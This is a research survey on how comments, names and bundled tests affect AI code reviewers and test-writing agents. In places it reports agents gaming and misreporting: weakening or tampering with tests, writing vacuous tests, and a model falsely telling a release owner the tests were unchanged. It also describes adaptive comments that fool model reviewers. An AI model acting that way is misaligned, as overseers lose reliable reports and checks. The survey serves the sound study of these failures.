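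Other work gives this explanation some support. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* found that claims about a program's author or an earlier verdict had 1.3 to 2 times as much effect when the weakness required reasoning about what the code does as when it had a recognisable surface pattern. In *Bias in the Loop*, the notes had the most effect on hard pairs. For the GPT model, the refined note raised accuracy on the code-writing task by about 15 points on hard pairs and by less than 1 point on easy ones, although the easy pairs left almost no room for improvement.

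But Thornton's three open models missed between 28 and 47 percent of the weaknesses in bare code. Many of the programs must have been uncertain cases for these models, and a comment should have changed the verdict in such cases. Yet the comments had no visible net effect on these models either.

The form of the requested answer may matter more. Moon and colleagues forced a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", and the comment bore directly on that choice. Thornton asked for a list of weaknesses. A reviewer writing a list can mention a doubtful line without penalty and never has to decide whether the whole program is acceptable, so a more lenient threshold may not change its answer. The requested answer can also shift the threshold strongly. In Jin and Chen's experiment, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a repair made it reject most of the correct programs.

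*Words Speak Louder Than Code* tested Thornton's subject with a forced choice. Eight models had to call code safe or vulnerable, and the surrounding claims shifted the verdicts of all eight. Average susceptibility across models was 23.5 percent when the paper compared a reassuring earlier verdict with an alarming one, and 18.4 percent when it compared a prestigious author with a junior one. Detections and false alarms rose and fell by nearly equal amounts while precision stayed flat, so the claims again changed the models' threshold without improving their discrimination. Reviewers can therefore be swayed by claims about the code even when the task is security review.

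The comparison is imperfect because those claims were in the prompt, alongside the code. The paper describes current models as resilient to adversarial comments inside the code. A reviewer may treat a statement in its instructions as information from its operator, and a comment as part of the code it has to examine. If so, the location of a claim matters as well as its content, and the prompt notes in *Bias in the Loop* probably had more effect than the same words would have in a source file. However, the two words at the top of the contest programs were in the source file, and they worked on the models of the time.

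Nobody seems to have varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A decisive experiment would take correct and faulty versions of the same programs, add the same comment to both, and ask one group of reviewers for a verdict and another for a list of faults.

Thornton's result is also limited because the comments were the same for every model. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on model reviewers, found that comments adapted to a particular reviewer succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which examines how such reviewers treat reports from scanning tools, contrasts Thornton's null result with several studies in which surrounding text did change security verdicts. Reassuring comments that an honest author writes out of habit resemble Thornton's fixed comments, but those from an author that had learned, through training or repeated attempts, which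 wording gets code accepted would resemble the adaptive attack.

### Newer models

Model age can't explain the whole disagreement between Thornton's study and the contest experiment, even if newer models are more robust. Two of Thornton's commercial reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are much newer than any model in the contest experiment, and they barely reacted to the comments. But the three open models in Thornton's study date from 2024 and did not react either. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is closely related to Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted faulty programs more than twice as often in the contest experiment when the comment called them correct.

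As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the "correct code" test on models from mid-2026 or later. Progress in coding alone does not show whether such comments still sway newer models. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, reviewers as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could hardly tell an author's faulty submissions from its correct ones. A comment might be expected to sway reviewers that uncertain, but the benchmark did not vary the comments.

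The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from *Solver to System*, in which Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested two generations of Google's Flash models on programs that simulate physical systems such as heat flow. They made a physically wrong version of each of 32 valid programs. In one condition, they replaced the comments with those from a solver for a different kind of equation. The model reviewer said whether the program was physically valid, then could run it and revise its answer.

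With extended reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 25 percent of the valid programs that had the wrong comments, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was robust to changes in comments and names, and never changed a correct verdict after running the code. Berman and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to better reasoning alone.

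This is encouraging for newer reviewers, but the programs were textbook solvers for well-known equations, which a strong model may recognise regardless of the comments. The comments also misdescribed what the code does rather than claiming it was correct. They made the older model reject valid programs, just as false task descriptions made reviewers stricter in the contest experiment. Gemini 3.7 Flash could check such a description against the code and find that it did not fit, whereas a comment like "Correct code" contains no description to check.

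## Docstrings and names that misdescribe the code

A docstring or a name describes behaviour, unlike the comment "correct code", so it can change what a reviewer checks as well as how strict the reviewer is. To judge a program, a reviewer has to compare what the specification requires with what the code does, but can end up using the author's description in place of either.

### Two ways to miss the shipping error

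The specification makes shipping free for an order of exactly 100, but the shipping function charges for it, and the docstring has the same error in the words "above 100".

In substitution, the reviewer checks the code against the description instead of the specification. It reads `total > 100` correctly, sees that it matches "above 100" and accepts the function, although the actual requirement is "100 or more". This mistake is easy to make even with the specification in view, because the two phrases look like paraphrases and differ only at 100.

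In shortcut reading, the reviewer relies on the description instead of the code. It sees that the function returns 0 when `qualifies_for_free_shipping` is true and concludes that every order qualifying under the specification ships free, without checking whether `total > 100` is true for a total of exactly 100.

Substitution hides a fault when the description matches the faulty code, while shortcut reading hides one when the description matches the specification. The table lists the possible combinations.

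| Program | Description agrees with | Likely result if the reviewer relies on the description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Specification and code | Correct acceptance |
| Correct | Neither | False alarm |
| Faulty | Code only | False acceptance, through substitution |
| Faulty | Specification only | False acceptance, through shortcut reading |
| Faulty | Neither | Rejection, possibly for the wrong reason |

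### False descriptions of contest programs

Moon and colleagues tested the two combinations in which the description agrees with neither. They had OpenAI's o4-mini add two or three comments to each of their contest programs. The comments had to misdescribe the code but include at least one or two terms from the problem description. Three of the researchers then checked that the code still worked as before.

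On the Java programs, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct code fell from 86.5 to 59.8 percent, while its accuracy on faulty code rose from 63.3 to 78.5 percent. With 200 programs of each kind, it rejected about 53 more correct programs and 30 more faulty ones. The other reviewers also became stricter. The table averages the published figures over the five languages. It also includes d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells correct programs from faulty ones and does not appear in the paper.

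| Reviewer | Correct programs accepted, without → with false description | Faulty programs accepted, without → with | d′, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% → 62.0% | 40.5% → 23.3% | 1.34 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.8% → 18.1% | 10.5% → 3.9% | 1.10 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 64.2% | 34.8% → 25.4% | 1.22 → 1.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0% → 48.5% | 20.6% → 14.7% | 1.23 → 1.01 |
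| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.6% → 25.1% | 20.8% → 10.0% | 0.88 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% → 4.5% | 9.9% → 2.8% | 0.48 → 0.22 |

The comment "correct code" changed d′ by no more than about 0.1. False descriptions lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3 for every reviewer, so they made the reviewers worse at judging programs as well as stricter. The calculation is rough, but the result is consistent with descriptions interfering with how reviewers read the code.

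Substitution and shortcut reading both lead to rejection here, so the verdicts alone can't show which one happened. The program appears to solve the wrong problem if the reviewer takes the false description as an account of the code, and the code fails to meet the requirement if the reviewer takes the description as the requirement.

One of Moon and colleagues' worked examples looks like shortcut reading. A group of people has to travel through six cities by train, bus, taxi, plane and ship, each with a limited capacity. The program correctly finds the smallest of the five capacities and calculates the travel time from it. When an added comment stated that the code ignored ship departures, the reviewer listed this as a fault, even though the program reads the ship's capacity along with the others. The reviewer also objected to a formula ending in "− 1 + 5" and proposed "+ 4", which gives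 the same result. It made this objection to two other versions that had no false description, so only the objection about the ship clearly came from the comment.

The comments in this example also criticise the code, with words such as "erroneously" and "incorrectly". The reviewer may have reacted partly to the criticism, just as reviewers reacted to the claim that a beginner had written the code. If many of the generated comments contain such words, the experiment overstates the effect of misdescription.

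Working through test cases helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only a little against the claim of correctness but much more against false descriptions. With this method, false descriptions in Python lowered accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8, and raised accuracy on faulty programs by 3.4 points instead of 13.0. The model wrote the tests before it saw the program, so they may have helped by giving it expected answers based on the specification rather than the comments. But when there were no comments, the method made the model reject more correct programs, lowering its accuracy on them from 79.7 to 63.8 percent.

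### A description that matches the fault

Bad documentation can make reviewers too lenient as well as too cautious. The comments in Moon and colleagues' study contradicted the code, which gave the reviewer a reason to object. The shipping docstring does not contradict the code, so a reviewer who relied on it would be more likely to accept the fault.

Moon and colleagues did not test this case, because they asked for comments that were wrong about the code. A test would need faulty programs whose docstrings accurately describe the faulty behaviour, and the same programs without docstrings. It would also need correct programs with accurate docstrings, to show whether the docstrings improve the reviewer's judgement or only make it more lenient.

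This untested case may be more common in practice than the tested one, because an author that misreads the specification will probably repeat the misreading in the docstring. A comment is more likely to contradict its code when someone changes the code and forgets to update the comment.

### Predicting what a program returns

Shortcut reading is easier to study by asking a model what a program returns than by asking it to judge the program against a specification. Asked what `shipping_cost(100)` returns, a model that evaluates the comparison would answer 5, and one that trusts a comment promising free shipping at 100 would answer 0.

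Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, put 1,279 questions of this kind to 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of these, 800 came from CRUXEval, a set of short synthetic Python functions, and 479 came from LiveCodeBench, which uses solutions that people submitted to programming problems. The researchers altered the programs without changing what they returned. An earlier version of the paper, by Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, gives the details of each alteration:

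- Generic names such as `f` and `Var_1` replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables.
- Misleading comments contradicted what nearby lines did. GPT-4o wrote a stock of such comments, and the researchers filtered them by hand.
- Misleading print statements put the same kind of text into lines that run but have no bearing on the answer.
- Misleading hints pointed to a plausible but wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote them as comments at a function's definition or return statement.

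Other alterations rewrote conditions in a more complicated form or added code that never runs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average when they answered without working through the steps.

| Alteration | Loss on CRUXEval | Loss on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names | 2.38 | 8.20 |
| Misleading comments | 11.98 | 15.96 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.28 | 14.95 |
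| Misleading hints | 7.09 | 17.83 |

The final version of the paper reports that the models lost an average of 23.2 percent of their original accuracy, or 13.8 percent when they reasoned step by step. These averages also include the effects of changes other than misleading text. In the earlier version, where the averages are nearly the same, half the weight goes to a setting that combines generic names, rewritten conditions and useless code. For misleading comments alone, the loss was 24.1 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 14.9 percent with it. For misleading hints, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 19.7 to 6.2 percent.

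Telling the models to ignore the comments did little unless they also reasoned step by step. On LiveCodeBench programs with misleading comments, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 39.7 to 41.8 percent when the model answered directly, and from 70.2 to 82.1 percent when it reasoned step by step. The 82.1 percent was still 10 points below its score on the unaltered programs.

Lam and colleagues also tested the reverse task, asking models for an input that would produce a given output. The misleading comments slightly improved the average score of models that answered directly. Several inputs can produce the same output, and the researchers found that models used the false comments to skip parts of the program and still reached a valid answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model followed the code.

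These results are evidence for shortcut reading, but they do not test substitution, because a reviewer could predict a return value correctly and still apply the wrong requirement.

### Models trained to reason at length

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All three scored above 93 percent on the unaltered programs. Misleading print statements lowered their scores by at most 3.6 points, while misleading comments lowered them by 2.7 to 12.3 points, depending on the model and the set of questions. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that the models still tend to treat comments as authoritative.

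The misleading hints lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by at most 2.3 points. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered o3-mini's score by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one, so more reasoning made it more vulnerable. At the high setting, its average reasoning on these questions also grew from 1,084 to 3,767 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

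QwQ-32B usually resisted the hints, but on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions it wrote more than 32,000 tokens without finishing. Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and describe one case in the slides for their paper. The model correctly worked out that the answer was −1, noticed a comment that gave the answer as 12, and tried to prove that 12 was right. It could neither prove this nor dismiss the comment. A false comment can therefore slow a reviewer down even when it doesn't change the answer.

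All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may do better, since Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted changed comments and names in the physics programs of Berman and colleagues.

### What models infer from names

A model can also guess what a function does from its name, without looking up the definition. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, found this in agents that could open a project's files but not run its code. The agents' main task was to decide whether two patches would pass and fail the same tests.

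One pair of patches came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and both seemed to produce "76" for the year 476. The first patch called `format()`. An agent with ordinary instructions assumed this was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. But the file defines its own `format()`, which expects a date rather than a number, so the first patch would crash.

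Ugare and Chandra reduced such guesses with a template that requires the agent to state what each patch changes and trace what happens in each test before drawing a conclusion. On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2 to 88.8 percent, though the model took almost three times as many steps. In the Django case, the agent using the template searched for the definition of `format()` and found the problem.

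Ugare and Chandra saw the same habit on RubberDuckBench, a set of 15 questions about how existing code behaves. The template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3 to 87.0 percent, which they attribute to correcting its tendency to guess from function names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved, from 84.2 to 84.8 percent. The template changed much more than the treatment of names, so these gains don't measure how much harm the guessing did. Even with the template, some of Opus 4.5's errors in a further test on patches came from guessing what functions in outside libraries did when their source code was unavailable.

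Nobody chose the name `format()` to deceive readers. A reader might make a similar guess about `qualifies_for_free_shipping`, but its definition is one line away, so checking it takes a reviewer much less work.

### Random names

Most reviewers became more lenient when Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in their contest programs with random strings of 24 letters. Averaged over the five languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose by about 5 percentage points for correct programs and 10 for faulty ones. GPT-4o's rose by 4.5 points for faulty programs but did not rise for correct ones. Acceptance rose more for faulty programs than for correct ones in five of the six reviewers, so the random names seem to have made faults harder to see.

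Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 characters and showed the Python programs to Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-character names made the model stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more characters made it more lenient, and it became more lenient as the names got longer. The researchers suggest that models may take longer names as a sign of sophistication.

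The length of the whole program may also matter. Adding eight functions that the program never called raised the same reviewer's acceptance of faulty Python programs from 36.5 to 53.4 percent. But two-character names add very little text, so length is unlikely to be the full explanation.

In one of the worked examples, a program calculates how many power strips a house needs, but prints 0 in cases where it needs one. The reviewer identified the error when the code had its original names, but when the names were random, it described the same branch and called the output of 0 correct.

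Models that repair code after a review are also sensitive to how the code is written. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) gave five such tools Java methods and reviewers' comments that the tools had already handled correctly, but altered the methods without changing their behavior, for example by renaming identifiers or reordering logic. The tools' ability to produce the correct revision fell by up to 45.3 percent. The largest drops came from changing the order in which the code runs, so names are only one of several surface features that affect how models handle code.

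### The value of accurate descriptions

Accurate names can help a model understand a program. In the output-prediction experiment, generic names lowered the models' scores much more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost more than 16 points on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the original function names, which were meaningful in LiveCodeBench but already generic in CRUXEval. Renaming can therefore remove useful information, which is one reason to be cautious about it as a remedy for misleading names.

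The evidence cannot show whether a model uses names to help it understand the code or simply guesses from them. A model that guesses from an accurate name will be right, and will lose accuracy when the name is removed, even if it never followed the code. Accurate names may therefore improve a reviewer's average score while leaving it vulnerable to the occasional wrong name.

Comments can also help models write code. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and two other families of models on 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects. They gave each model the code that came before each bug. The models reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as they produced the known fix. When the researchers added automatically generated comments to that code, most of the models reproduced fewer of the bugs.

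Comments generated from the buggy code also improved Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes, so accuracy can't be the only reason comments helped. Jesse and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of comments may be useful. These models were completing code rather than judging it, so the result only indirectly supports giving comments to a reviewer. The more direct evidence is weak, since truthful warnings barely helped the commercial models in Thornton's security reviews.

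## Tests that arrive with the code

A passing test looks more like evidence than a comment or docstring does, because a false comment or docstring doesn't cause a failure. A test usually calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Testers call the source of that answer an oracle, and for a bundled test the oracle is the author. A pass therefore shows that the code does what the author expected in the cases the author thought of, but not that the author expected the right thing.

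### How faulty code can pass

A bundled test can pass on faulty code in at least four ways:

- The test repeats the author's misunderstanding, so its expected answer is wrong in the same way as the code.
- The test is vacuous, meaning that it would pass even if the behaviour it names were broken.
- The test replaces a real component with a stand-in, or mock, whose answers the author wrote.
- The author loosened or deleted the test after the code had failed it.

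The shipping function illustrates both the repeated misunderstanding and the loosened test. The table shows the results of three tests for an order of exactly 100 on the faulty and repaired functions.

| Test for an order of exactly 100 | Faulty function (`>`) | Repaired function (`>=`) |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 0, as the specification requires | Fails | Passes |
| Expects 5, from the author's misreading | Passes | Fails |
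| Accepts 0 or 5, after the author loosened it | Passes | Passes |

The test that expects 5 precisely checks the wrong rule, and it can lead a programmer to undo a correct repair. The loosened test looks like a working test because it would still catch a function that crashed or returned 7. A reviewer can find the problem in either test by comparing it with the specification, which allows only one answer at 100, but not by seeing only the line "1 passed".

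Vacuous tests can be harder to spot, because every statement in them may be true. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document manager. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. It chose a mailbox whose messages the function had already seen, so the function had nothing to process. The test asserted that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions still passed when the benchmark replaced the function with `return 0`. A test with unread messages would have failed with that replacement, because the working function marks them as read. GPT-5.4's test might still catch a function that processed old mail twice, but it gives no evidence that the function processes mail at all.

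Programmers use mocks for reasons such as the real component being slow, costing money or needing a network connection. But a mock returns whatever the author believes the real component would return. Suppose the shop's checkout gets each order's total from a separate basket service. The author thinks the service reports whole euros, but it reports cents. In the test, a mock returns 150 for an order of 150 euros, and shipping is free, as it should be. In the live shop, an order of 60 euros arrives as 6,000 and also ships free, though it is too small to qualify. The test checks the code against the author's belief about the service, so it can't reveal that the belief is wrong.

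A loosened test can end up as weak as a vacuous one, but it replaced a stronger version that the code failed. That failure was probably the best evidence anyone had of the fault, and loosening the test removed it.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass as evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | faulty)

The prior odds are the odds that the program is correct before the test result is known, and the posterior odds are the odds after a pass. The fraction compares how often correct and faulty programs pass. If both pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

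Suppose that four programs in five are correct, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Someone who has never seen the code writes tests from the specification, and these pass on 95 percent of correct programs and 20 percent of faulty ones. The author's own tests pass on 99 percent of correct programs and 90 percent of faulty ones. These inputs are illustrative, not measured:

Independent tests: 4 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 19, or 19 to 1

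The author's tests: 4 × 0.99 / 0.90 = 4.4, or 4.4 to 1

The same calculation for 1,000 programs shows where the difference comes from.

| Tests | Correct programs that pass, of 800 | Faulty programs that pass, of 200 | Share of passing programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| The author's own | 792 | 180 | 18.5% |

Before any test, 20 percent of the programs were faulty, so passing the author's tests barely changes the probability that a program is faulty. On correct programs alone, the author's tests even look slightly better, because they raise fewer false alarms.

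Two things push the rate at which faulty programs pass their author's tests towards 100 percent. The author may have misread the specification in the same way when writing the code and the tests. The author also usually runs the tests before handing over the work, and changes the code or the tests until they pass. The reviewer therefore rarely sees a failure, although one would be informative. With these inputs, a failure is ten times as likely for a faulty program as for a correct one, so it would turn odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the program into odds of 5 to 2 against it.

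Adding more tests helps less than it seems to, because tests based on the same misreading pass or fail together, so they don't each multiply the odds as independent evidence would. If the shipping function's author had added tests at 100 for five countries, all five would pass, and the reviewer would know no more than after the first.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer sees only the result. A reviewer who reads the test that expects 5 at an order of exactly 100 can work out that a correct function would fail it, so a pass shows that the code is wrong. A reviewer can therefore learn more by checking a bundled test against the specification than by running it.

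### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. They used three collections of Python problems and five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model attempted each problem ten times. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, and dropped any that failed more than half of the problem's reference tests. For each problem, they then chose the program that failed the fewest tests, so that the remaining faults were hard to find.

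The models then wrote tests both in a conversation where they had just delivered the faulty program and in a new conversation with only the task description. A set of tests detected the fault if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The models detected about 14 percent of the faults in the continued conversation and 25 percent in the new one. All five did better in the new conversation, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

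Seeing the code was enough to cause most of this loss, even without the conversation. In new sessions, models given the description and the faulty code detected 13.2 points fewer faults on average than models given only the description. The description made little difference once models had the code. Those given only the code detected 1.9 points fewer faults than those given both, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. This resembles a reviewer who checks code against its docstring and forgets the specification.

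Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests afterwards, did not close the gap. The number of tests did not explain it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and questioned its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. The tests ran more than 90 percent of the code lines in nearly every arrangement, and this share was not consistently related to fault detection.

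The best explanation is that the expected answers were wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test produced different outputs on the faulty program and the reference solution, whatever answer the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often produced the fewest such differences, although they detected the most faults. Tests written with the code in view reached the faulty behaviour, but their expected answers apparently often matched the faulty output, as in the author's test at 100. The researchers did not check the expected answers directly, so this is an inference.

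These figures allow a rough check of the illustrative odds. If every correct program passes and every undetected fault gets through, a pass raises odds of 4 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1 for tests written after the faulty code, and to about 5.3 to 1 for tests written from the description. The first result is close to the illustration, but the second is far below the illustrative 19 to 1. Writing tests from the description improves them, but they still aren't good at finding hard faults. Similarly, few of the test suites that reviewers wrote for themselves in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark could tell a faulty program from its correct twin.

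In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same influence in older models. They had 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, write tests for tasks from three collections, and counted a test as accurate if the correct program passed it. When the prompt contained the task description and correct code, 73.9 percent of the tests were accurate, compared with 47.1 percent when the code was faulty. With the description alone, about 72 percent were accurate, which suggests that adding correct code helps little and adding faulty code does much harm.

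Huang and colleagues also tested bugs from real projects. The models' tests found 13.5 percent of the bugs when the prompt contained the corrected code and 7.1 percent when it contained the faulty code. These figures cover only 41 of 993 tasks, because the models produced no correct tests for most of the others. They also found that faulty code misled the models less when the models had written it themselves, but the later experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues shows that the problem persists when a model tests code it has just delivered.

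Current frontier models also miss mistaken assumptions that their checks and examples share. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check whether someone else has completed a task correctly. The models could test their checkers on solutions they wrote themselves. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest overall, wrote a checker that permitted only certain operations and left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its own trial solution left out the same query, so the trial could not expose the mistake. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden test set.

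Across the 19 models, the checkers rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of valid ones. Such strictness is invisible to a reviewer of bundled tests, because a test that wrongly requires the author's own choices passes on the author's code and fails only on someone else's correct code.

### How common vacuous tests and mocks are

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, measured vacuous tests, which pass even when the behaviour they should check is missing. They deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three coding agents write new ones. Then they replaced every function body with one that did essentially nothing, such as `return None` in Python, and counted the tests that still passed. The table shows the average share per project.

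| Author of the tests | Python | C++ | Rust | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 10.1% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 7.4% | 14.8% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 7.9% | 10.1% | 13.2% | 10.7% |

By this measure, agents wrote vacuous tests at about the same rate as people, roughly one in ten. The agents' average was half a percentage point lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.6 points below the human rate to 2.6 above.

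The measure misses many weak tests because it detects only those that pass when the code does nothing. If the function's body is replaced by `return None`, the result is neither 0 nor 5, so the loosened shipping test fails. The measure would therefore count it as sound, even though the test can't detect the fault that matters.

The agents' tests caught between 72 and 82 percent of the small bugs that Pasternak and colleagues planted in the projects, compared with 63 percent for the human tests. They therefore missed 18 to 28 percent, which is close to the 20 percent assumed for independent tests in the odds calculation. But the agents wrote these tests for working code, and the researchers planted the bugs afterwards. When someone reviews a new feature, the fault may already have been in the code when the author wrote the tests. The planted bugs may also be easier to catch than the hard faults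 in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, so timing may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

The number of passing tests is a poor measure of their quality. Claude Code wrote 299 tests per project on average and Codex wrote 47, but Claude Code's tests caught only 9 percentage points more of the planted bugs. A reviewer who finds "299 passed" more convincing than "47 passed" is mostly responding to how many tests the author tends to write.

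*TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave six coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and checked the agents' tests against versions of the applications that each violated a single requirement. It found that the agents could implement specifications that they could not test.

Some agents write vacuous tests more often than others. *TensorBench* (2026) asks agents to add features to a software framework and counts a run as successful if both the existing tests and the agent's own new tests pass. Language models judging the runs flagged 17.0 percent of Qwen3's and 5.4 percent of Gemini 3.1's for suspected adversarial behaviour, mainly because of vacuous tests. The reported rates for vacuous tests alone are 25.5 and 17.9 percent, apparently over a narrower set of runs. The word "adversarial" may be too strong, since an agent can write a vacuous test without intending to deceive. *TensorBench*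 acknowledges that a pass shows only that the implementation and its tests are consistent with each other, and treats the two models' success rates as upper bounds.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) has the best figures on mocks. It covers more than 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, from 2025 in 2,168 software projects with configuration files for coding agents. Agents changed test files in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent for other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26 percent of the others.

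These percentages measure how common mocks are, and many of the mocks were probably appropriate. Hora and Robbes did not examine which ones hid a fault. They identified mocks by words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in tests, and counted a commit if it introduced at least one new such name. An agent that makes larger commits would therefore score higher without relying more on mocks. They also identified agents by each commit's author details, so an agent's work counts as human if those details don't identify the agent. Still, the difference gives a reviewer a reason to check what a passing test actually ran, particularly when the code mainly communicates with another system.

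### Loosened and deleted tests

Loosened tests are harder to count, because an edit may legitimately correct a wrong test or reflect a changed requirement. To classify an edit, someone has to compare both versions of the test with the specification.

Edits to existing tests are common. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents and found that 37 percent changed at least one test file. Human annotators read those 472 fixes and found that 25 percent modified existing test cases without adding new ones, while another 19 percent did both. Only three fixes removed tests. The study does not report how many of the modifications weakened a test.

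Many of Codex's edits replaced golden files in a single project. A golden file stores a program's expected output, and a test compares new output with it. Regenerating the file saves the current program's output as the expected output, so the test is bound to pass. That is harmless if someone has checked the new output, but a pass does not show whether anyone did.

Pasternak and colleagues offer a more direct estimate. They read the recorded reasoning from 675 runs in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests, and found unsound expected answers in the final tests of 75 runs, or 11.1 percent. In some, the agent had recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test that preserved it. In others, it had weakened a check until the check no longer established the intended property. The 11.1 percent covers all these cases, so the rate for weakened checks alone must be lower. The researchers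 had removed the projects' original tests, so the agent was weakening its own drafts.

In *TensorBench*, where agents could weaken or delete existing tests, the judges found adversarial behaviour of any kind in at most 1.5 percent of runs for five of the seven agents. Outright tampering therefore seems rare when an agent can succeed honestly, but it could be much more common when the agent can't. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, creates that situation by making the tests contradict the specification, so that a program can pass only by violating the specification or exploiting the tests. Results from such tasks show how agents behave when they can't succeed honestly, but are little help in estimating how often that happens.

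Deleted tests are especially easy to miss because a results summary counts only the tests that ran. If an author deletes the one failing test out of 20, the summary changes from "19 passed, 1 failed" to "19 passed". Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an accidental version of this problem on a healthcare platform built by coding agents. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so checks that had stopped running dropped out of the total. Some of the platform's backup monitors had a different weakness. They confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. The platform's operator, who had no training in software engineering, concluded, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed this single case from interviews and project records,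 so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What reviewers do with a loosened test

No controlled study appears to have tested a model reviewer on the same code with different bundled tests, so it is unknown how much a passing test changes the reviewer's verdict, or whether it has more effect than a comment such as "correct code". Konstantinou and colleagues already have most of the material for such a study, including faulty programs, correct solutions and tests written with and without sight of the code. A model could review each program with each set of tests in turn and with none.

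The nearest evidence is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 240 teamwork tasks. In some tasks, a model takes over work from a weaker model that has cheated, approved someone else's misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the model taking over must check the work, repair it and report the problem truthfully.

In one task, the model reviews a programming exercise that an education company plans to release to 40,000 students, and has to tell the release owner whether the tests pass. The test file originally required two different answers for the input 900, 784 (the correct one) and 576, so no program could pass. Only the company's curriculum board was allowed to change the file, but a senior engineer loosened the check to accept either number. The engineer labelled the commit "answers cleanup" and described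 it as a correction to the explanations for students. After the change, all the tests passed.

Two models in succession accepted the result without opening the commit log. Qwen3-14B ran the tests, read the test file and the code, and reported a pass. Claude Opus 5.5 then took over, read the same files and noticed that the check for 900 was looser than necessary, but it still told the release owner, "Neither the tests nor solution.py were changed." In a separate run from the same starting point, Claude Fable 5.1 opened the log, found the edit and reported that the tests passed only because of it.

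The program was correct, so releasing it would not have given students a faulty solution, but the report wrongly presented the pass as the result of unchanged tests. Opus 5.5 could see from the file that the check was loose, but only the log showed that someone had loosened it. An information barrier should therefore still let the reviewer see how the test files have changed. The reviewer should also read the log carefully, because its label for the commit, "answers cleanup", was itself a form of author framing.

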